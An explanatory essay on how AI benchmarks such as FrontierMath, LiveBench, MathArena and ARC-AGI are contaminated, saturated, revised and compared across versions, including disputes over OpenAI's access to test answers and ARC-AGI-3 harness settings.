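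On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which Epoch AI had not publicly mentioned before. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known either. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, but for a final set of 50 it would receive only the questions.

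OpenAI had therefore tested its own model on questions it had paid for, and it had the answers to most of them. The 50-problem set was not yet finished. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the score but couldn't vouch for it until an independent test was complete. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized for the secrecy and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Critics replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If OpenAI scored dozens of small experimental models on FrontierMath, it could learn which changes to its training methods raised scores and keep those. Part of the resulting gain could come from fitting to that benchmark.

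Outsiders also had trouble checking what the announced scores meant. According to a comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI announced more than 25% for its smaller o3-mini model under some conditions, but Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such a gap, including a better harness, more computation and a different selection of problems.

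### Did access to the answers matter?

By the time of GPT-5.4, Epoch AI could compare an OpenAI model's results on problems OpenAI had and problems it didn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these figures for GPT-5.4 Pro, not counting the few problems that are public:

| | Private problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Score on those | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
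| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had inflated the scores, the model should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It scored 10 points higher on those problems in Tiers 1–3, but the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be large or zero. It scored much lower on them in Tier 4. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two attempts, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of these were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

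The comparison assumes that both groups of problems are equally hard. Running models from Anthropic and Google on the same two groups would be a stronger check. If only OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI could see, that access would be the likely reason.

Published work can also make a secret question easier. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one Tier 4 problem, and it appears to have found a shortcut in a 2011 paper that the problem's author had not known about. The rules allow models to look up papers, so this was fair, but the shortcut required less work than the author had intended.

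### From 5% to 97.6%

量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site known in English as QbitAI, traces how Tier 4 was saturated in 14 months. At its launch the best score was about 5%, and all models together had solved three problems. Later scores, including those from Epoch AI and OpenAI, were:

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
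|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | revised |

The test changed partway through this rise. OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while using it, and Epoch AI began an audit in which AI models flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems across all four tiers had errors. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of which are public.

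The revision can't explain much of the rise. Even if all three problems solved by the time of the launch were kept in the revised set, they would make up only 7% of its 41 private problems. But the errors lowered the highest score a model could get on the original version. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems the models of the time could solve with unlimited attempts. Some of the problems that seemed too hard for them may have had wrong reference answers.

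These errors probably remained for 19 months partly because the questions were secret. Outside researchers found the faults in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone could read its questions. Few people outside Epoch AI could read FrontierMath's. OpenAI had access, which critics objected to, and that access allowed it to notice the errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI had never seen 20 of the original 48 problems, and the revision removed at most 7 of those 20. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to more of the problems, at least 13 of the 41 were new to it, and GPT-6 Astra failed at most one of them. Leaked solutions therefore can't account for the result. Repeated scoring can't account for much of it either, because a few dozen published scores reveal very little about problems whose answers are large numbers.

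GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

Epoch AI has since built a test with no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, each of which a model must prove or disprove with a computer-checked proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

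### Do private tests saturate more slowly?

FrontierMath is only one test, and Akhtar and colleagues looked for a general pattern in their 60 benchmarks. They measured saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the expected noise:

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items and $\alpha$ sets how much the test's size counts. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the usual standard error of the gap. The default, $\alpha = 0.5$, replaces $n$ with its square root because the tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results.

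The choice matters a great deal. For a test of 10,000 items with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 94%, the index comes out as follows:

| Weight | Items counted | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 100 | 3.2 points | 0.31 | 0.91 | very high saturation |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 10,000 | 0.32 points | 3.1 | 0.00007 | very low saturation |

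The same scores can put the benchmark in either the highest or the lowest of five categories. Some discount for size is reasonable, since real tests are often noisier than the simple formula implies. But the default multiplies the standard error by ten for a test of 10,000 items, while the correction Miller found for grouped questions was threefold.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation. When they changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation reasonably well, but the finding that nearly half are highly saturated depends on the default $\alpha$ of 0.5. Giving test size its full weight can only lower that count.

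The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. It would be 0.95 on a 10,000-item test where the best model scores 12% and the fifth-best 11%, although that is a clear case of what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

In that study, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger $n$ lowers the index even when the scores are identical.

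Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and concluded that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation. But they had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If private tests saturated at the overall rate of 48%, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four were saturated, so even that result, the most favourable to secrecy, would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The study therefore gives little reason to think that secrecy slows saturation, but it can't rule out a considerable effect.

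### Leaked answers and better models

Secrecy protects a test against leaked answers if the evaluators also control how they run it. To test a model on its developer's servers, they have to send the developer the questions. For this reason, Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers. Outside organizations with secret safety tests face the same problem.

Keeping questions secret doesn't stop scores from rising as models improve, and a test that did stop this would be useless. Tier 4 became saturated mainly because models learned to solve research-level mathematics problems, as their results on open problems confirm. Its designers kept the questions secret enough for the score to be meaningful, but the test eventually had no questions left that were hard for the models.

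Secrecy also can't stop a developer from training on similar tasks. A developer can read the 12 public FrontierMath problems to learn what kind of question to expect, then pay mathematicians to write thousands more. A model trained this way will do well on private questions of the same kind, but its score won't show whether it can do mathematics that doesn't end in a checkable answer. To find that out, designers need private questions that differ in kind from the public ones. The makers of the ARC-AGI tests have tried this.

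## Do tests that keep changing stay informative?

Dynamic benchmarks, whose designers replace or add questions over time, are a strong defence against contamination because a model can't have memorized a question written after its training ended. But new questions aren't always harder than old ones, and every change makes it more difficult to compare a new model's score with an old one's.

### Questions newer than the model

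LiveCodeBench collects problems from three programming-contest websites and labels each with its release date, so evaluators can test a model using only problems published after its training data ends (*LiveCodeBench*, 2024). There is good evidence that the dates matter. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which models did far worse on contest problems published after their training data ended. On earlier problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code.

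This protection lasts only while new problems keep arriving. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench in July 2026 was still version 6, whose 1,055 problems date from May 2023 to April 2025. A model trained on data from 2026 may have seen any of them. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still calls LiveCodeBench "continuously updated" and tests models on a recent part of version 6.

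The testing company Vals AI no longer runs LiveCodeBench on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page, Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 90.5%, and the top ten models were within 3 points of one another. GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, scored 86.6%, four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On about 1,000 problems, a four-point gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce, so something other than programming ability probably affects the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol used just over half as many tokens (word fragments) per problem as GPT-5 Mini, so it may have scored lower because it reasoned less.

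Refreshed versions of SWE-bench apply the same idea to software repair by adding bug reports filed after a model's training. But each new task needs new hidden tests. OpenAI's audits found that such tests are often faulty, and changing the tasks faster leaves less time to check them.

LiveBench is broader, with about 1,000 questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of them each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that they would replace the whole test in about six months. They hold back each batch of new questions for a month, which keeps about a sixth of the test private. They aimed for tasks on which the top models would succeed 30% to 70% of the time, and in 2024 the best overall score was 64.7%.

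Replacing old questions with new ones has not kept the leading models' scores distinguishable. On the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1, LiveBench scored 0.99 and LiveCodeBench 0.77, though the index's default setting exaggerates saturation on tests of this size. Developers can also train models for many of LiveBench's new questions in advance, because they have the same form as the old ones. In one task, for example, a model has to correct typing errors in the summary of a recent scientific paper. The summary is new each time, but a developer can train the model on any number of others.

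### New contests for people

Mathematics contests regularly supply new problems that their organizers have already checked for originality. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on seven competitions, running most tests within days of each contest. They also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than this adjustment predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest that developers are less likely to have trained on.

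Even a new contest can contain old ideas. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and 1 of the 30 in HMMT, had already appeared online in a similar form. Most of these were among the easier problems, and they can't explain the best results. GPT-5 averaged 95% on AIME 2025, so even if it solved all eight only because it had seen something like them, it still solved about 93% of the other 22. A greater concern is that a contest is certain to be new only to models released before it, and GPT-5 came out six months after AIME 2025, by which time the problems themselves were online.

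Models saturated MathArena's original contests within a year. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports that MathArena's published results in September 2026 showed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scoring 100% on AIME 2026. The problems had been new in February, but they were no harder than usual, and the models had improved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena team, reports that GPT-5.5 also scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs.

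The team has since retired all but one of its original benchmarks and added harder kinds of task. One set turns results from the latest research papers into questions with a definite answer. Its June 2026 questions clearly separated the two models, with GPT-5.5 scoring 84% and Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 70%. MathArena stays informative because people keep designing new types of test, which takes much more work than adding problems from each new contest.

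### Generated puzzles and future events

Generating new questions with a computer program takes less work than having contest organizers write them. LiveBench generates zebra puzzles this way, using clues such as "the person that likes garlic is on the far left" to determine who has which nationality, food and hobby. The number of possible arrangements grows from 216 with three people and three attributes to about 25 billion with five of each, too many for a model to memorize.

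As with the typing errors, though, a developer can train a model on any number of similar puzzles, and skill at puzzles can be narrow. In LiveBench's early results, from 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the best score of the leading models on reasoning, a category made up largely of logic puzzles, with 72.3%. It scored only 40.9% on language, where the overall leader scored 68.7%.

ForecastBench tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak. The main drawback is delay, because evaluators can't score a question about next year's inflation until next year, when better models may have replaced the one they tested. Luck also has a large effect on scores, since an 80% forecast may have been a good estimate even if the event doesn't happen. Evaluators therefore need many questions about events that don't all depend on the same election or oil price.

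### Repeated rounds against the current model

Dynabench is a platform for rounds like those of Adversarial NLI, in which people try to defeat each newly trained model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models would keep improving if this went on for many rounds. In their simplest mathematical model, each round has three steps:

1. Researchers train a model on the current collection of questions until its error rate there is at most $\epsilon$.
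2. People find the questions that this model gets wrong, among all the questions of interest.
3. The next collection combines the original questions with every set of errors found so far, in equal shares.

The final system answers by majority vote among the models from all the rounds.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the original questions are representative. The first model gets 1% of questions wrong. Those errors make up half of the second collection, so a second model with a 1% error rate on that collection can repeat at most 2% of them, which is 0.02% of all questions. Similar reasoning applies to the other pairs of models. After three rounds, at most 0.11% of questions get wrong answers from two or more of the three models, so the majority vote makes at most about a ninth as many errors as the first model. In general, three rounds reduce the error from $\epsilon$ to something proportional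 to $\epsilon^2$.

After that, progress can stall. Shirali and colleagues proved that in the worst case the error stays at or above $\epsilon^2/8$ no matter how many rounds follow. In the example that is about 0.001%, so later rounds might still help, but they can't guarantee the kind of improvement the first three brought. This is because each set of errors becomes a smaller part of the collection as new sets arrive. Once the collection has 100 equal parts, a model can fail one entire part and still have an error rate of only 1%, so it can go back to making errors that earlier rounds had corrected.

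Wrong or random labels make the problem worse. If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the questions have such labels, those questions soon fill a substantial part of the collection, because no model can learn to predict the labels. A single round of adversarial collection causes the same build-up, and with repeated rounds, each one adds more faulty questions.

A more elaborate design lowers the error further. Organizers run three rounds, combine the resulting models, and use the combination's errors to start another three rounds, for nine rounds in all. The resulting error is proportional to $\epsilon^3$, but not reliably below $\epsilon^3/2$, and the design would be hard to organize. The longest real project that Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20 rounds.

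They also simulated the simple design on photographs and on language-inference questions. They kept only items that an existing model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The majority vote's error still levelled off above zero, and runs that began badly did not catch up.

The theory optimistically assumes that people find every kind of error a model makes, so real projects are likely to face further obstacles. But its conclusion is about whether the rounds produce better models. Evaluators who use each round's questions only for testing, not training, don't need to worry about forgetting, but the questions in round five were written against a different model from those in round four. An unchanged score could therefore mean no progress or a lot of it.

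### How updates break comparisons

The same difficulty affects every dynamic benchmark. Suppose a model answers 420 of 600 questions correctly, or 70%. The designers then replace the 100 easiest questions with harder ones. The model had answered 95 of the old questions correctly but answers only 40 of the new ones correctly, so its score falls to 61%, although the model hasn't changed.

Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, so comparisons within a release are fair. Mixing scores from different releases can produce absurd rankings. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench Leaderboard* put o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, in first place with 84.6%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 80.7%. The most likely explanation is that the list mixes releases in this way.

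The simplest way to compare scores across versions of a test is to run old models on the new version. This becomes expensive as the number of models grows, and it is impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. When the old models can't all be rerun, analysts have to use the models tested on both versions to estimate how the scores relate.

### Linking tests through shared models

Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a version of it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

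$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fix them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

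Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, both it and a new test have a slope of 1, and only model B has taken both. B scores 88% on the old test, which at that slope means its capability is two units above the test's difficulty, or 2. B scores 27% on the new test, which means its capability is one unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test has a difficulty of 3.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
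|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken (predicted 12%) | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken (predicted 98%) | 73% | 4 |

Models A and C both scored 73%, but on this scale C is three units ahead. That lead depends on the tests' slopes. If the new test's slope were 2, the same scores would give C a capability of 3. One model that took both tests can't show which slope is right, so analysts need several. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The MathArena team uses a similar method to estimate the scores of models it hasn't run on every test.

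Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The rate seemed to rise in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. But the researchers' method for detecting accelerations also found one 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that contained none.

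Ho and colleagues also looked for benchmark-specific fitting by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with ten on which they had not. If developers tune models to the benchmarks they advertise, models should seem more capable on those than on the rest. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the view that recent progress is mostly fitting. The test could miss fitting, however, because a developer can train on a benchmark without publishing a score, and fitting to the general style of benchmark questions would raise both estimates.

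A single number also doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### Does one unit always mean the same amount?

The researcher Gregory Lewis argued in 2026 that no existing scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals. On a thermometer, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. The claim that AI progress doubled its speed in 2024 requires a scale with this property.

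In item response theory, the intervals depend on the assumed curve. With the curve above and a slope of 1, improving from 50% to 73% is a gain of 1 unit, and improving from 73% to 96% is a gain of 2.2. With a straight line, the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the curve, so the data don't establish which spacing is correct.

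Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve leaves the broad picture much the same. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new "reasoning" models were especially good at. He calculates that they also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The formula can correct for steeper slopes only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If the shapes differ, a change in the tests could look like an acceleration in the models' progress.

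Ho and colleagues found support for the acceleration in a separate measure, the time horizon, which also seemed to grow faster from 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Lewis replies that the time-horizon tasks change in a similar way. The short ones are mostly single actions and the long ones are whole projects, and models began to move from one group to the other at about the same date. He admits that his explanation is far from conclusive, but it means the two measures may share an error instead of confirming each other.

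His last objection is about construct validity, and would apply even to a scale that measured test performance perfectly. His example is time horizons, which were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

Claims about the order of models hold up reasonably well despite these problems. Epoch AI, which publishes a regularly updated index based on Ho and colleagues' method, reports that GPT-4 held first place for about a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change those periods or the lag between two developers. A developer that reaches in June the level another reached in January is five months behind on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.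 Such claims still depend on which benchmarks go into the index, and the gaps between models must be larger than the margin of error.

Claims about how much computing power a given level of capability requires depend only partly on how the capability scale is spaced. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed to reach a fixed level falls about sixfold a year. The idea of such a fall requires only that two models be at the same level. The sixfold figure, however, assumes a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of computation, so it depends on the scale's spacing. When they instead compared models at similar levels directly, the yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. We can therefore be much more certain that training is becoming more efficient than of the rate.

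Claims about the relative size of improvements are unreliable because they depend on the curve used to fit the scores. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0. Another curve that fits the scores equally well could give a different ratio between the two steps.

Lewis's argument is less damaging to forecasts if someone converts them into observable results. Ho and colleagues' trend reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, which means little by itself, but they translate it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Evaluators will be able to check that prediction by giving models long tasks, whether or not the scale's units are equal.

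## What did the three ARC-AGI tests show?

Designers of a saturated benchmark can replace the whole test instead of some of its questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games, have done this twice and plan to do it again. They also published what they thought a high score would mean before any system achieved one, so readers can compare those claims with the ones they made afterward.

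### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the first test in 2019 with an essay, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill through enormous amounts of practice or by building in the answers. On his account, a program that plays a game well after ten attempts is more intelligent than one that needs ten million. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. Without its weights and sums, his formula is roughly

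$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it learns from practising the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that practice. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet built a test that limits both priors and experience.

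Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" grid in each pair. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only what Chollet called core knowledge, such as recognizing objects and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help.

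Chollet wrote that if a system could solve the test's puzzles at a human level, people could program it by giving it a handful of examples, and it could do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. In the same essay, he admitted that nobody had established the test's validity and that the puzzles might be less diverse than he hoped.

### Five years without a solution, then o3

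AI systems did poorly on the first test for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest now run by a nonprofit foundation. Its grand prize required an open-source program to score 85%, and the winning entry that year scored 53.5%.

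On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called the result a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said that passing the test did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because the puzzles were meant for training, but it makes the score weaker evidence that o3 could learn from almost no practice. The 87.5% result also cost about $4,500 per puzzle, by ARC Prize's later estimate. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model running with less computation, and it scored 53%. But by December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle, which showed that a high score could be repeated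 without such high spending.

Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which people it is compared with. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on an online forum, reports that two people tested the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. In an independent study, 1,729 crowdworkers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set. On that evidence, o3 did worse than the two testers and probably better than the average crowdworker.

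### The second test and the colour code

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. A person needs about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first test and about 300 seconds in the second. ARC Prize tried the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The average participant solved about 60%, while the released version of o3 scored under 3%.

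Scores rose much faster than on the first test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest's winning entry, from a team at Nvidia, reached 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% for a system from the company Poetiq, which used a commercial model to write and repair code for each puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, eleven months after the test's release.

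ARC Prize believes that part of this rise came from fitting models to the benchmark. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training covers so many kinds of puzzle that few of the private ones are still unfamiliar to the model. The Decoder made a similar charge in an article titled *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

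ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with prompts that gave each grid as an array of digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stood for. Yet Gemini's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model had learned a good deal about ARC-AGI in training.

That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much the exposure helped. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages, and knowing that 6 means magenta doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. A better way to measure fitting would be to swap the digits around or change the format and see how far the score falls.

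The private puzzles could not have exposed this kind of fitting because they were the same type of puzzle as the public ones. Practice on imitations would raise scores on both.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make the third test, ARC-AGI-3, which was released on March 25, 2026. The test consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

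ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the developers' servers. The other 55, the fully private set, are for the contest. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones, with mostly different mechanics, so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less.

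They also counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solution programs. To exclude games that a player could win by luck, they required that random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The designers again used human testers to calibrate difficulty. They recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. A typical attempt took about seven minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

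### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores how economically a player learns each game, as well as how far the player gets. For each level the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of moves the AI made, including those it spent exploring, and $h$ is the human baseline. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it earns $(10/20)^2$, or 25%.

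| AI's moves, where the human baseline is 10 | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| never finishes | 0% |

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and fails the others scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many moves as people do on those three levels, it scores 10%.

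At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The harsh formula doesn't explain scores this low. ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. To score only 0.5%, Opus 4.6 must have failed levels carrying at least seven-eighths of the total weight.

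The formula gives people low scores too. Someone who needs 14 moves where the baseline is 10 earns 51%, and the baseline excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. To score 100%, a player has to keep up with the median finisher on every level, which most people don't.

### OpenAI's objection to the harness

ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It instructed the models to win the game and told them that their whole reply would be carried into the next turn. It kept scores from specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard because it argued that a future AGI should not need such help and that a harness can contain its designers' own strategies.

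*ARC-AGI-3* argues that a harness's success on games its designers had seen does not carry over to unseen ones. Its main evidence came from a harness built at Duke University around three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with and without it. This evidence is weak because neither game was among the original three, and the harness did carry over to one of them.

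In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported on ARC Prize's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Both models still scored below 1%, and ARC Prize traced their failures to reasoning errors. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI examined similar records for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and blamed the harness for much of the trouble.

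OpenAI pointed to two features of the official set-up. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 40 past screens. People need about 50 moves for one level of a public game, so a model that was still exploring might no longer see its first moves by the time it finished the level.

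OpenAI then ran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Both of those scores are from the 25 public games, so they show that the settings roughly tripled the score. ARC Prize's official 7.8% for the same model is from the semi-private games, and comparing it with 38.3% would wrongly suggest a fivefold increase. It isn't clear which set is easier, because ARC Prize described the public games as easier at launch but describes them as harder in its current testing policy.

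OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, and its post recommends its newer programming interface to customers, but the argument is still a good one. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same procedure as far as possible, and no human tester had to forget their reasoning after each move. The two settings also help with other long tasks, so the gain doesn't come from tailoring the model to the test. ARC Prize can reply that the model could record any information it needed in its replies, and a later model did this very well.

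In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness designed for these games. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan its moves. The method is ingenious, but the 99% score is weak evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar games. The public games were available to anyone designing a harness, and the team reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. ARC Prize had already released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a high public score doesn't prove that a system can work out a new game.

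### From 7.8% to 99.9%

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, in which a model keeps only its visible notes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that kept its private reasoning and summarized long conversations. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

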